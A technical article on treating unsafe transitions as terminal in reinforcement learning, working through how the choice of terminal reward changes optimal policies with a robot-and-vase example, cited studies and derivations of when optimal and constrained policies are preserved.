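# Treating unsafe transitions as terminal in reinforcement learning: effects on the optimal policy, and when to do it

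## What it means to mark a transition as terminal

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Rewards rarely cover everything the designers care about. For example, a robot rewarded for delivering parcels loses nothing for knocking over a vase on the way, unless the reward accounts for vases. One common fix is to edit the agent's experience instead of the reward function. A person or a program marks a step as unsafe, and the training code records that step as the end of the episode (one complete run at the task) with a reward chosen by the designers, regardless of what would have happened next.

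This edit, which we can call terminal relabelling, often takes only a line or two of code, but it can have large effects. The algorithm learns only from the recorded steps, so it solves the problem that the edited records describe. The best behaviour in that problem may not be what the designers intended.

### States, actions and values

Most work in reinforcement learning models the task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that, given the current state, earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next. One step of experience is a tuple (s, a, r, s′) of state, action, reward, and next state. Many algorithms keep a large store of these tuples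 and train on samples from it, and transitions are usually marked as terminal in that store.

A policy π is a rule for picking actions. Its quality is the expected discounted return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, in which a reward counts for less the later it arrives. With γ = 0.9, ten points two steps from now count for 8.1 today. V^π(s) denotes the expected return from state s under policy π, and Q^π(s, a) the expected return from taking action a first and following π afterwards. Without the superscript, V(s) and Q(s, a) denote the highest values that any policy can reach. These obey a recursive relation, the Bellman equation:

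Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ V(s′) ], where V(s′) is the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′.

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. An optimal policy takes a highest-valued action in every state, and if several actions tie for the highest value, there is more than one optimal policy. Only the ranking of actions within each state matters, so an edit that shifts some Q-values by a hundred points but preserves every ranking doesn't change which actions are optimal.

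### Terminal states

Some states are terminal. The usual definition appears in *Learning to Drive in a Day* by Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), an experiment in which a real car learned to follow a lane: the agent cannot leave such a state, and every action there earns zero reward. A sum of zeros is zero, so the value of a terminal state is zero by definition, with nothing to estimate. In code, each tuple carries a "done" flag d, equal to 1 on the last step of an episode, and the algorithm trains its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

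r + γ(1 − d) Q(s′, π(s′)).

When d = 1 the second term vanishes, however much the algorithm had previously expected from s′.

A terminal state has zero future value whether the episode ended well or badly. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano and colleagues, 2022), which uses the video game Super Mario Bros. as its test case, divides terminal states into goal states and unsafe states. Only the reward for entering the state can distinguish a finished level from a lost life, so the done flag alone is a poor label for unsafe states. Research on safe learning often assumes that unsafe states can be recognised either by the end of an episode or by an explicit cost signal, and *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) states this assumption openly. The end of an episode identifies an unsafe state only if goals and interruptions are marked in some other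 way.

An episode may be cut off by a time limit or stopped because an experimenter wants the machine back. The future after such an interruption still has value, since the car could have driven on. Kendall and colleagues built an "undo" command for these cases. When another driver wanted to use their test road, they stopped the episode, discarded it and restored the model to its state before the run. Sometimes, though, the time limit is part of the task. In a simulated driving task from *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (2025), the agent has 7,500 time steps to cover 150 metres and receives the same penalty for running out of time as for a collision.

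### A robot, a shortcut and a vase

Suppose a robot must reach a goal by either a shortcut of two moves or a longer route of four, and it stays on the route it chooses. Each move gives a reward of −c, except the last, which gives 10, and the discount factor is 0.9. The first move of the shortcut breaks a vase. The reward function doesn't depend on whether the vase breaks, so that move also gives −c.

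Applying the Bellman equation backward from the goal gives the values. The final move on either route is worth 10, and the move before it is worth −c + 0.9 × 10 = 9 − c. The shortcut has only two moves, so 9 − c is its value at the start. The long way has two more moves. From the last move back to the first, its values are 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29 when c = 0. When c = 3, they are 10, −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6, −3 + 0.9 × 6 = 2.4 and −3 + 0.9 × 2.4 = −0.84.

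| Route from the start | True value | c = 0 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, 2 moves | −c + 0.9 × 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Long way, 4 moves | −c − 0.9c − 0.81c + 0.729 × 10 | 7.29 | −0.84 |

The shortcut's return is higher by 1.71 × (1 + c), which is positive for any move cost c of zero or more, so the optimal policy in the original problem breaks the vase.

The designers don't want the agent to take the shortcut, so they flag its first move. A flagged transition is a step (s, a, s′) that a rule, a person or a model has marked as unsafe or unwanted. The designers' goal can then be written as a constrained problem: maximise the original reward using only policies that never make a flagged transition. Here the only solution is the long way, even at c = 3, when the trip loses 0.84 points on balance. The value of continuing in a state is the value of the best unflagged action there. At the start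 it is 7.29, or −0.84 when c = 3.

*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) calls a constraint tight if the best unconstrained policy violates it, and loose if that policy would respect it anyway. The vase constraint is tight by this definition. The paper's examples of loose constraints are simulated walking robots whose episodes end when they fall. A robot rewarded for running forward gains little by lying on the ground. Ending the episode early mainly saves training time when the constraint is loose, but when it is tight, termination has to change which action is best.

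### The edit itself

Terminal relabelling rewrites the record of a flagged transition:

(s, a, r, s′) becomes (s, a, k, end).

Marking a transition as terminal keeps its state and action but replaces its reward with the terminal reward k and its next state with a terminal state, "end". The record no longer contains the true transition, meaning the reward and next state that the real environment would return for that action. For the robot, (start, shortcut, −c, halfway) becomes (start, shortcut, k, end). The value of the shortcut changes from −c + 0.9 × 10 to k, which includes neither the cost of the move nor the 10 points at the goal, while the long way keeps its old value. If the training code treats every record of the flagged step the same way, the algorithm is now solving a different MDP, the relabelled problem, in which the optimal choice depends on how k compares with 7.29 or with −0.84.

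Subtracting points without ending the episode is different from marking the transition as terminal. With a penalty of p for the vase, the shortcut is worth 9 − c − p, and the robot prefers the long way only if p exceeds 1.71 × (1 + c), which is 1.71 at c = 0 and 6.84 at c = 3. The penalty has to outweigh any reward the robot can still collect after the harm. Relabelling the transition as terminal removes everything that follows it, so k has to represent all of it.

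Published versions of the edit differ in notation, and the difference can hide a large factor. Sun and colleagues add a new absorbing state, which the agent never leaves, and attach a termination reward to it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) makes each unsafe state lead back to itself forever with a penalty of C per step, for a discounted total of −C/(1 − γ). The equivalent single value on the step into the unsafe state is k = r − γC/(1 − γ), where r is the ordinary reward for that step. With C = 1, k is r − 9 at γ = 0.9 and r − 99 at γ = 0.99, the discount factor used in the paper's experiments. Copying C from one program into k in another can therefore give a value that is wrong by two orders of magnitude.

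Sun and colleagues also cover tasks with a budget, where the episode ends only once accumulated costs pass a limit. Whether a step is terminal then depends on the costs of earlier steps, so the state must include the running total to keep the problem Markov. A flat prohibition, such as the one on breaking the vase, doesn't require a running total.

### Who raises the flag

The edit treats mistaken and correct flags the same way, so it matters where the flags come from. Often they come from a hand-written rule. In the simulated driving task, a collision ends the episode with a reward of −50, and so does covering less than three metres in 500 time steps, so slow driving is flagged as well as danger. *SafeAdapt* (2026) starts from a division of all states into safe and unsafe ones and counts an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state. The flag is then on the action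 rather than the outcome. This makes no difference for the robot, because the shortcut always breaks the vase. But when an action's outcome depends on chance, flagging the action also marks as unsafe the runs in which nothing went wrong.

When nobody can write down a rule for which actions are unsafe, a person can watch the agent and judge. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a human overseer watch Atari games for four and a half hours and block any action the overseer deemed catastrophic, such as moving the Pong paddle too near the bottom of the screen. They then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions and replace the overseer. They tuned its threshold to miss as few catastrophes as possible, which meant accepting false alarms. In a scheme that ends episodes, each false alarm would discard a harmless step and everything after it. Robotics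 researchers still use human takeovers as a training signal. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, which gives a negative reward when an intervention begins and so does not have to assume that the human's correction was nearly optimal.

Flags can also mark where a learned model may be inaccurate. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a fixed dataset, with no further access to the environment, to learn a model of the environment, then trains the agent inside that model. Its detector flags every state and action for which it cannot guarantee the model's accuracy. The model may well be right about a flagged step, and the step may be harmless.

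### Executed, blocked or only imagined

Two records of the form (s, a, k, end) can look identical even when the flagged step took place in only one case.

Kendall and colleagues' car carried out its unsafe actions. When it left the lane and could not recover, the safety driver took the wheel and the episode ended. The reward was forward speed, with no separate penalty for a takeover, so k was the ordinary reward of the last step, and the only punishment was losing the reward for the distance the car did not drive. When an unsafe action is executed, the true transition occurs, and an engineer can log it before the edit overwrites it.

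The value of k is not always chosen deliberately. *SafeExplorer* (2026) keeps whatever reward the environment gives on the terminating step, and the sign of that reward differs across its three robot tasks. HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, receives an explicit −1. Go1, a four-legged robot, receives 0. Ant, also four-legged, still receives its constant bonus of 1.0 for being healthy, minus the control and contact costs of that step. Anyone judging an existing edit should check k in the stored data before trusting a description of it.

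A blocked action never reaches the environment, so the vase is still whole and there is no next state to log for that action. If the training code writes (s, a, k, end), neither k nor the ending came from the environment. In the scheme of Saunders and colleagues, the overseer sees each proposed action before it reaches the game, replaces an unsafe one with a safe one and records a penalty. The game then continues from wherever the safe action led, which is a different edit with its own difficulties.

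Imagined steps, which occur only inside a learned model, can be marked terminal too. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each predicted next state an energy, a score that is high when the prediction lies far from anything in the data. If the energy exceeds a threshold, a "virtual terminal signal" stops the simulated run and sets the future value from that state to zero. The method averages over several predicted next states, so the cut can be partial. If half of them exceed the threshold, that half contributes no future value and the rest count as usual. Kidambi and colleagues address the same problem with a harsher penalty, sending the agent to an absorbing HALT state with a negative reward. Setting the future value to zero is cautious only where the real future is worth more than zero, which is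 not the case for the long way at c = 3.

Thomas and colleagues train on both real and imagined steps. Real violations end the episode, and short simulated runs (ten steps in their main experiments) let the algorithm penalize an accident before the robot has one. When an imagined step breaks a vase, no real vase has broken, and nobody can be sure that one would have. If the real environment permits a trial, someone can run the step to find out.

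## Choosing the sign and size of the terminal reward

Designers who flag a transition must also choose its terminal reward, k. In the relabelled problem, an action that always leads to a flagged transition has a value of exactly k. An optimal agent takes that action if k is higher than the value of continuing with the best unflagged action, avoids it if k is lower, and may do either if the two are equal.

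### The comparison for the robot

The robot's optimal first move depends on k and on the move cost c:

| k | c = 0 (continuing is worth 7.29) | c = 3 (continuing is worth −0.84) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | breaks the vase | breaks the vase |
| 5 | long way | breaks the vase |
| 0 | long way | breaks the vase |
| −0.5 | long way | breaks the vase |
| −1 | long way | long way |

If moves carry no penalty, k = 0 is enough to keep the robot from breaking the vase, because breaking it forfeits the points at the goal. Even k = 5 works, although it is a positive reward for breaking the vase. With a move penalty of c = 3 and k = 0, the robot breaks the vase to avoid further penalties, and the long way is better only if k is below −0.84. The robot avoids those penalties only in the edited records, because in the real house nothing ends when the vase breaks and the next move is still penalized.

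With a move cost of c, the long way is worth 7.29 − 2.71c, so k = 0 protects the vase only while c is below 2.69. Some training code sets the done flag but leaves the ordinary reward in place, which makes k equal to −c here and protects the vase until c reaches about 4.26. A designer who raises the move cost to make the robot hurry can exceed either limit without changing the done flag.

### Why an unpenalised ending attracts or repels

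If every ordinary step gives the same reward r and the task never ends by itself, continuing is worth r/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, this is 100 if r is +1 and −100 if r is −1, so ending with k = 0 lowers the agent's return by 100 in the first case and raises it by 100 in the second. If the rewards have mixed signs, the effect depends on their discounted sum from the current state onward.

The optimal policy may still enter an unsafe state when the terminal reward k is negative. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) give an example with a goal two moves from the start, an unsafe terminal state one move away, and a reward of −1 per move. If entering the unsafe state also gives −1, the optimal policy goes there, because the total reward is −1, compared with −2 for reaching the goal. The optimal policy goes to the goal only when the penalty for entering the unsafe state is larger than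 2.

For the same reason, behaviour depends on where designers set the zero of the reward scale. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment. They model death as a terminal state worth zero. For a version of AIXI that is given a correct model of its environment, they prove that non-negative rewards make the agent avoid any action leading to certain death, and that negative rewards make it take such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the rewards down to the range from −1 to 0 is enough to reverse the agent's behaviour. These agents are incomputable, and Martin and colleagues warn that real ones may behave differently. However, the proofs compare zero with the value of continuing, and that comparison applies to any agent that maximises expected return.

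Adding a constant b to every reward normally leaves the best policy unchanged. With termination, it can change the best policy because the steps after the end don't receive the constant. The value of continuing forever changes by b/(1 − γ), so the terminal reward k has to change by the same amount to compensate. At γ = 0.99, subtracting 1 from every reward requires lowering k by 100. Ordinary endings, such as reaching the goal, need the same correction.

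### Agents that quit and agents that merely survive

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows the attraction of termination in inverted pendulum balancing, a standard control problem. When the objective consisted of costs, ending the episode early created a false optimum in which the controller drove the pendulum to termination to avoid further costs. Adding an alive bonus, a fixed positive reward for each step before the end, removed it, as did writing the objective as rewards instead of costs.

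The opposite bias, toward staying alive, can be mistaken for skill. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out that a reward of +1 for every step alive and 0 on death is enough for a high score in the Atari game Breakout, because staying alive there means hitting bricks. They removed the done signal to measure what agents learn from curiosity alone, which rewards them for reaching situations they predict badly. The agents still tended to avoid dying, even without a terminal reward, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict well and so found less rewarding.

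In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task, an agent can survive without landing. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, had a supervisor stop any run in which the craft descended too quickly near the ground. RLIF, the method that penalises only interventions, learned to stay away from the ground altogether. Its reward is zero for both hovering and landing, so the agent has no incentive to land.

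Pronovost and colleagues also tested the effect of termination by itself. Their method fine-tunes an existing policy using an objective that keeps the agent close to that policy and penalises interventions. They set the penalty to zero, which should have left the policy unchanged, but recorded each emergency stop as terminal. Interventions became rarer and the success rate collapsed. They attribute this to a stopped agent losing all the later reward for staying close to the original policy, a loss that outweighs everything else. They now treat a stop like a time-limit cut-off with a penalty of 1, so the training target is −1 + γV(s′) instead of −1.

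### The absorbing-state bias in imitation learning

In adversarial imitation learning, the reward function is learned instead of written by hand, so its sign often goes unchecked. A classifier called the discriminator estimates D(s, a), the probability that a step came from an expert's demonstrations and not from the agent, and the agent's reward is a function of D. A common choice in GAIL, the best-known method of this kind, is −log(1 − D), which is never negative. Another is log D, which is never positive. Implementations usually give terminal states a value of zero with either formula, so the first favours long episodes and the second favours short ones, even before the discriminator has learned anything.

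*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov et al., 2018) gives an example in which an expert moves from one state to a second and then to the goal. With the positive formula, an ideal discriminator gives a reward of about 0.3 for the first move, 0.477 for the final move and almost 0 for a step back. At γ = 0.99, the expert's path has a discounted return of 0.77. An agent that makes the first move, steps back, repeats the first move and then finishes gets 1.06, so it earns more by looping once than by imitating the expert perfectly.

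They also ran an agent with an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every step, so every step earned the same positive reward and the reward contained no information from demonstrations. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose true reward includes a survival bonus, this agent scored around 1,000, which was roughly a third of the expert's score and better than directly copying the expert's actions. A good score on such a task is weak evidence that the learned reward is right. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, agents with the same reward formula failed completely even with 600 demonstrations.

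A reward that can take either sign doesn't solve the problem. AIRL, a related method, uses the reward log D − log(1 − D). Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy steps, so most rewards are negative and agents commonly learn to end episodes early. The value of continuing changes during training, while the terminal value stays at zero.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two tendencies survival bias and termination bias. In its experiments, GAIL with log D failed when episodes could end in several ways. Any ending stops the penalties, so the agent has a reason to take the nearest one, whether or not it is the goal.

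*DERAIL* (2020) provides a small test for these biases. The agent can alternate between two states until the time limit or move to a third state and end the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards survival does well on the positive version and badly on the negative one, and the reverse is true for an algorithm biased towards ending early. A biased algorithm can therefore look excellent if it is tested on only one version.

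Kostrikov and colleagues address this problem by learning a reward for the absorbing state too. They add an indicator to the state that marks when an episode is over, so the discriminator can be trained to compare where the policy's episodes end with where the expert's do. The value of ending an episode is then learned from the demonstrations instead of being zero by default.

### One payment or a payment forever

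Their absorbing state gives its reward on every step, like the penalty loop of Thomas and colleagues. The other convention is to give a single reward k on the flagged step. If the flagged step keeps its ordinary reward r and the penalties of −C per step begin one step later, the loop is equivalent to k = r − γC/(1 − γ).

Mixing the conventions can reverse the optimal choice. For the robot at c = 3, a loop that gives a reward of −0.5 per step after the vase breaks is equivalent to k = −3 − 0.9 × 0.5/0.1 = −7.5, so the robot goes the long way. Entering −0.5 as the one-off k instead puts the terminal reward above −0.84, so the robot breaks the vase. The opposite mistake, entering 7.5 as C, makes breaking the vase worth −70.5. The robot still avoids the vase, but the penalty is more than nine times the intended one.

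A misplaced done flag causes a similar error. If the step into the loop has d = 1, the training target drops the future term and so leaves out the rewards that follow. That step needs d = 0, and the replay buffer needs transitions from within the loop so that the algorithm can learn the loop's value. Kostrikov and colleagues add such transitions. In theory they could have calculated the value directly, but they found this much less stable in practice.

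If the loop's penalties begin on the flagged step and C is larger than the worst ordinary per-step penalty, then for any discount factor γ < 1 the flagged action is worse than any future without a flagged step. For the robot with c = 3, any C above 3 is enough. A one-off k needs rechecking whenever γ changes, because the value of continuing depends on γ. Undiscounted problems (γ = 1) need a one-off k, because the loop's penalties add up to minus infinity.

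### How far below the value of continuing

For the robot at c = 3, every k below −0.84 gives the same optimal policy, but a very large penalty can slow training. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried penalties between 0 and −5 in a small grid world with lava, and the larger penalties took longer to learn from. They propose estimating the penalty during training as the lowest reward or value estimate seen so far minus the highest. With accurate estimates, the robot's penalty at c = 3 would be −3 − 10 = −13, which is well below −0.84 without being extreme.

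Designers can also check a penalty by comparing the returns of whole episodes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) used nine published reward functions to compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Without discounting, seven of the nine functions gave the crashing car the higher return.

A harder test, applied to the two that passed, measures how often a car may crash before staying parked becomes the better choice. Suppose a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0, and a crash halfway through a trip earns 5 − 50 = −45. Driving then breaks even when 10p − 45(1 − p) = 0, where p is the chance of success. That gives p ≈ 0.82, so this reward function favours driving as long as fewer than about 18% of trips end in a crash. A penalty that looks severe next to the reward for one trip can still make reckless driving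 the better choice. Even the strictest of the nine published functions would favour driving under a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the estimated rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

A large collision penalty can stall learning, because an agent that drives badly at first may correctly learn that it is better off parked and never gather the experience it needs to improve. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests starting from a better policy, or raising the penalty gradually until it reaches its true value. Both approaches keep the true penalty in the final objective, whereas a permanently small penalty might make learning easier but would leave the trained agent with the wrong objective.

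### When a large positive terminal reward is deliberate

If k is much larger than the value of continuing, the agent heads for the flagged transition, sometimes from far away. With γ = 0.9, a terminal reward of 100 received after five ordinary moves is worth about 59 at the start, before subtracting the cost of the moves. Designers sometimes want this behavior.

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) uses the attraction to make an agent explore. The agent keeps a model of its environment in which every action starts out marked unknown. In the model, each unknown action gives the maximum possible reward, Rmax, and leads to a fictitious state that the agent never leaves and that gives Rmax at every step. The agent follows the best plan in this model for a fixed number of steps, then plans again. If it has tried an action often enough before then, it marks the action known, replaces the fictitious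 outcome with the observed reward and transition frequencies, and plans again immediately. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that each plan either earns close to the best achievable average reward in the real environment or has a good chance of producing new information. With high probability, the agent reaches near-optimal reward in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

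The optimistic label in R-max is temporary, but removing it requires many real trials. The proof uses a cautious threshold for calling an action known. With ten states, a planning horizon of ten steps, a maximum reward of 1 and an allowed error of 0.1, the threshold is at least 64 billion tries per action. Brafman and Tennenholtz also say their results matter mainly where every state can be reached from every other, so that no mistake is permanent. An environment where the agent can break a vase doesn't meet this condition, because the damage can't be undone. The HALT state of Kidambi and colleagues has the same structure but a reward of the opposite sign, and is meant for cases where trying an unknown action is impossible or too dangerous.

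Engineers can also train a separate agent to find failures in a simulator. They give it +1 for a flagged transition and 0 for everything else, then use its runs as test cases for the agent they intend to deploy. With γ below 1, the failure-finding agent learns to cause failures sooner. With γ = 1, the optimal value of a state is the highest probability of failure that any policy could produce from that state.

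### Terminal rewards that measure risk

Terminal rewards can help estimate danger without being used to choose actions. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Such records cover too few alternative treatments to identify the best one, but they may contain enough bad outcomes to identify treatments to avoid.

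Fatemi and colleagues set up two decision problems with the same states and treatments and no discounting. A transition to death gives a reward of −1 in the first problem, and a transition to recovery gives +1 in the second. All other rewards are 0, so any negative number in the first problem would rank the treatments in the same order. They chose −1 because it turns values into probabilities. If Q_D(s, a) is the optimal value of treatment a in the first problem, −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest achievable probability of death after that treatment. This probability is the sum of the chances of dying immediately, entering an irrecoverable state (a "dead-end" in their terms) and dying later despite the best possible care. In an irrecoverable state, every treatment has Q_D = −1.

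These values limit a treatment policy, which should choose a treatment with probability no greater than 1 + Q_D(s, a). If a treatment leaves an 80% chance of death even with the best later care, Q_D is −0.8 and the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. The values learned with the +1 reward provide a second estimate, which helps confirm a suspected irrecoverable state when data are limited. Fatemi and colleagues estimate that 12% of the treatments given to patients who later died reduced their chances of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. Nobody could test the alternative treatments on the same patients, so these figures depend on the learned values being accurate. Deep reinforcement learning tends to overestimate values, which makes the method miss some dangerous treatments but raise fewer false alarms.

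### When it is a sign error

Setting k above the value of continuing is a mistake if the agent that learns from it will also be the one acting and should not make the flagged transition. This mistake is easy to make by confusing costs with rewards. Safety research often writes penalties as positive numbers, so a C of 1 means a reward of −1. If a programmer copies C into a self-loop without adding the minus sign, the loop is worth +100 at γ = 0.99 instead of −100.

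A positive k isn't always an error, though. The four-legged Ant robot in *SafeExplorer* can keep part of its healthy bonus on the step that ends an episode. Staying healthy would earn the same bonus on every later step, so ending the episode is still worse as long as the control and contact penalties are smaller than the bonus.

More experience doesn't correct a sign error, because terminal relabelling overwrites each new record of the flagged step with the same k. If breaking a vase is wrongly labelled as good, it stays labelled that way however many vases the agent breaks. R-max, by contrast, replaces its optimistic label once the agent has tried an action enough times.

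## Checking whether the optimal policies are preserved

There are two separate checks on a terminal relabelling. The first is whether it keeps the optimal policies of the original problem. The second is whether it gives the same optimal policies as the constrained problem, in which the agent never makes a flagged transition. For the robot with c = 3 and k = −5, relabelling preserves the constrained optimum but not the original one, because the robot no longer takes the shortcut. The designers wanted this result, but if the flag was a mistake, they would have preferred to preserve the original optimum instead.

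The two preservation results below are original derivations from the Bellman equation, not theorems from a paper, although published work comes close to one of them. They assume finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1, and flags on actions, so that a flagged action always produces a flagged transition. Q and V are the optimal values in the original problem, and Q_k and V_k are those in the relabelled problem. The edit changes the Bellman equation in one place:

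Q_k(s, a) = k if a is flagged in s, and Q_k(s, a) = E[ r + γ V_k(s′) ] otherwise.

### Keeping the original optimum

Suppose k is below the true value Q(s, a) of every flagged action, and at least one optimal policy never takes a flagged action when followed from the start. Then the policies that are optimal from the start in the relabelled problem are exactly the original optimal policies that never take a flagged action when followed from the start.

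The first step of the proof is to show that the edit cannot raise any state's value. Substituting V into the right-hand side of the relabelled equation gives each unflagged action its old value Q(s, a) and each flagged action the value k, which is lower than its old value, so no state's value goes up. Lower inputs never produce higher outputs, so repeating the update cannot raise any value either. The repeated updates converge to V_k, so V_k(s) ≤ V(s) in every state.

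The optimal policy that avoids flags never uses an edited record, so it earns the same return, V(start), in both problems. V_k(start) is therefore at least V(start). By the first step it is also at most V(start), so the two are equal.

Any policy that is optimal in the relabelled problem must start with an action worth V(start). A flagged action is worth only k, which is less than V(start). An unflagged action is worth V(start) only if it was optimal in the original problem and leads only to states where V_k and V are again equal. The same argument applies in every state the policy reaches, so the policy takes only actions that were optimal in the original problem and never a flagged one. Conversely, every original optimal policy that avoids flagged actions still earns V(start), the most that any policy can earn after the edit.

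The proof still works if k is only required to be below V(s), the value of the best action, in every state s with a flagged action. For example, if a flagged action's true value is −500 and the best alternative's is 6, k = 0 is low enough, even though it overstates the flagged action's value by 500.

The optimal policy can change if either condition fails. The condition on k fails if the vase is on the long way and k = 7. The shortcut is then harmless and worth 6 at c = 3, but the robot abandons it to break the vase. The other condition fails if the vase is on the shortcut, because the only optimal route then starts with a flagged action. With k = −5, the robot takes the long way. With k = 0, it would still choose the shortcut, but only because k is above −0.84. The records stop at the vase, so they contain nothing about what to do halfway along the route.

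When several policies are tied for optimal, the edit can shrink the set of optimal policies. Suppose the house has two shortcuts of equal length, both worth 6, and only one passes the vase. Before the edit, the robot could take either shortcut or choose between them at random. After the edit, only the shortcut that avoids the vase is optimal. The robot loses no reward, but all the original optimal policies remain optimal only if none of them ever reaches a flagged action.

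Even when terminal relabelling preserves every optimal policy, it generally doesn't preserve the ranking of the others. In the harmless shortcut example, with the vase on the long way, suppose the robot can also stand still forever at −3 per step, which is worth −30. In the original problem the long way, at −0.84, is much better than standing still. With k = −100 it is much worse, so an agent that hasn't yet found the shortcut learns to stand still. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that many algorithms aren't guaranteed to find a global optimum, so it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies, not only the best ones.

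### Keeping the constrained optimum

Let V_con(s) be the best value that a policy can reach from s without ever taking a flagged action. It satisfies its own Bellman equation:

V_con(s) = the largest E[ r + γ V_con(s′) ] over the unflagged actions in s.

If every state has an unflagged action and k is below V_con(s) in every state, then V_k equals V_con everywhere, and the relabelled and constrained problems have the same optimal policies.

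The proof is to substitute V_con into the relabelled Bellman equation. In each state, the best unflagged action has value V_con(s) and any flagged action has value k, which is strictly less. The maximum is therefore V_con(s), so V_con solves the equation. With a discount factor below 1, the equation has only one solution, so V_k = V_con. Unflagged actions therefore have the same values in both problems, and flagged actions are never optimal, so both problems have the same optimal actions.

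For the robot at c = 3, the lowest constrained value is −0.84, at the start, so the condition is k < −0.84. The condition doesn't depend on the flagged action's true reward or next state, so designers can meet it without knowing what would have happened after the vase broke. They don't need the exact constrained values either, because any k below −30, the return from losing 3 points on every step forever, is low enough.

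The optimal policy in the relabelled problem also never takes a transition whose record was edited, so its value there equals its true value. If training has gone well, the learned value of −0.84 at the start accurately predicts the return the robot will get in the house.

Checking k only at the start can miss a violation of this condition. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for picking up a parcel on its first move and then has three moves home at −3 each. Without flagged actions, the trip home is worth −8.13 and the whole task is worth 10 − 0.9 × 8.13 = 2.68. A terminal reward of 0 is below 2.68, so it passes a check at the start. But if the robot can reach a vase from where it picks up the parcel, breaking the vase is worth 0 and going home is worth −8.13, so the optimal policy collects the parcel and then breaks the vase. Designers need to compare k with V_con in every reachable state that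 has a flagged action.

The other condition fails if some state has only flagged actions. For example, the original house could have a side room that gives the robot 5 points on entry, but where every way out breaks a vase. This room is a simple example of an irrecoverable state. With k = −1, entering is worth 5 − 0.9 = 4.1, compared with −0.84 for the long way, so the robot goes in even though k is below the constrained value of every state that has one. To keep the robot out, k would have to be below about −6.5.

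In *Safe Value Functions* (2021), Massiani, Heim and colleagues prove a similar theorem that covers such states. They study deterministic systems and subtract a penalty from the reward when the system reaches a failure state. If there is a fixed limit on how long a doomed system can take to fail, there is a finite threshold for the penalty. With any penalty above it, every optimal controller avoids failure wherever possible and is also optimal among the controllers that do so. Like the derivation above, the theorem concerns exact values. Massiani and colleagues note that it no longer applies when a neural network represents the values, because the estimates for safe and unsafe states then affect each other. Whether a finite penalty is still enough in that case is an open question.

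If the agent is only nearly optimal, the safe policy must beat the unsafe one by a margin. With k = −1, breaking the vase is just 0.16 worse than taking the long way, so a small estimation error could reverse the choice. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) requires every policy within some distance ε of the best to be admissible, which for the robot means setting k at least ε below −0.84. Discounting shrinks the margin as the flagged action gets further from the start. With γ = 0.9, a gap of 1 point ten moves away is worth only 0.35 at the start.

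Banihashem and colleagues change only the rewards and look for the smallest change that makes an admissible policy optimal. Finding this change is NP-hard, even approximately. The designer has to choose which admissible policy to make optimal, and there can be exponentially many. Terminal relabelling avoids this search because its rewards don't have to stay close to the original ones. Any sufficiently low k works, and the unflagged rewards determine which admissible policy is best.

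### The cost of a flag

The constraint reduces the true reward by V(start) − V_con(start). For the robot at c = 3, this is 6 − (−0.84) = 6.84 points per episode, and lowering k further doesn't change it. The designers give up this reward to keep the vase unbroken. A penalty that doesn't end the episode would also have to exceed 6.84 before the robot changed its route, so flagging the shortcut amounts to judging that the vase is worth at least 6.84 points.

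Suppose instead that there is no vase and the camera has mistaken a shadow for one. The edited records are the same as when the vase is real, so the optimal policy is too. The robot still loses 6.84 points per episode, but now it protects nothing. With further training, it avoids the shortcut more consistently, so an engineer has fewer true transitions to log and compare with the flag.

If some flags are wrong, the designers have to divide the total points lost by the number of correct flags. If only one flagged shortcut in four has a vase, the robot gives up 4 × 6.84 = 27.36 points for each vase it saves.

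Wrongly flagging an action doesn't lower the optimal return if some optimal policy never takes that action. Several wrong flags can still lower it together, which makes the loss hard to find by checking one flag at a time. In the house with two equal shortcuts, suppose that neither has a vase. Wrongly flagging either shortcut alone has no effect on the optimal return, because the other is just as good, but flagging both lowers it by 6.84. An engineer who tests each flag separately against the original problem would find both harmless.

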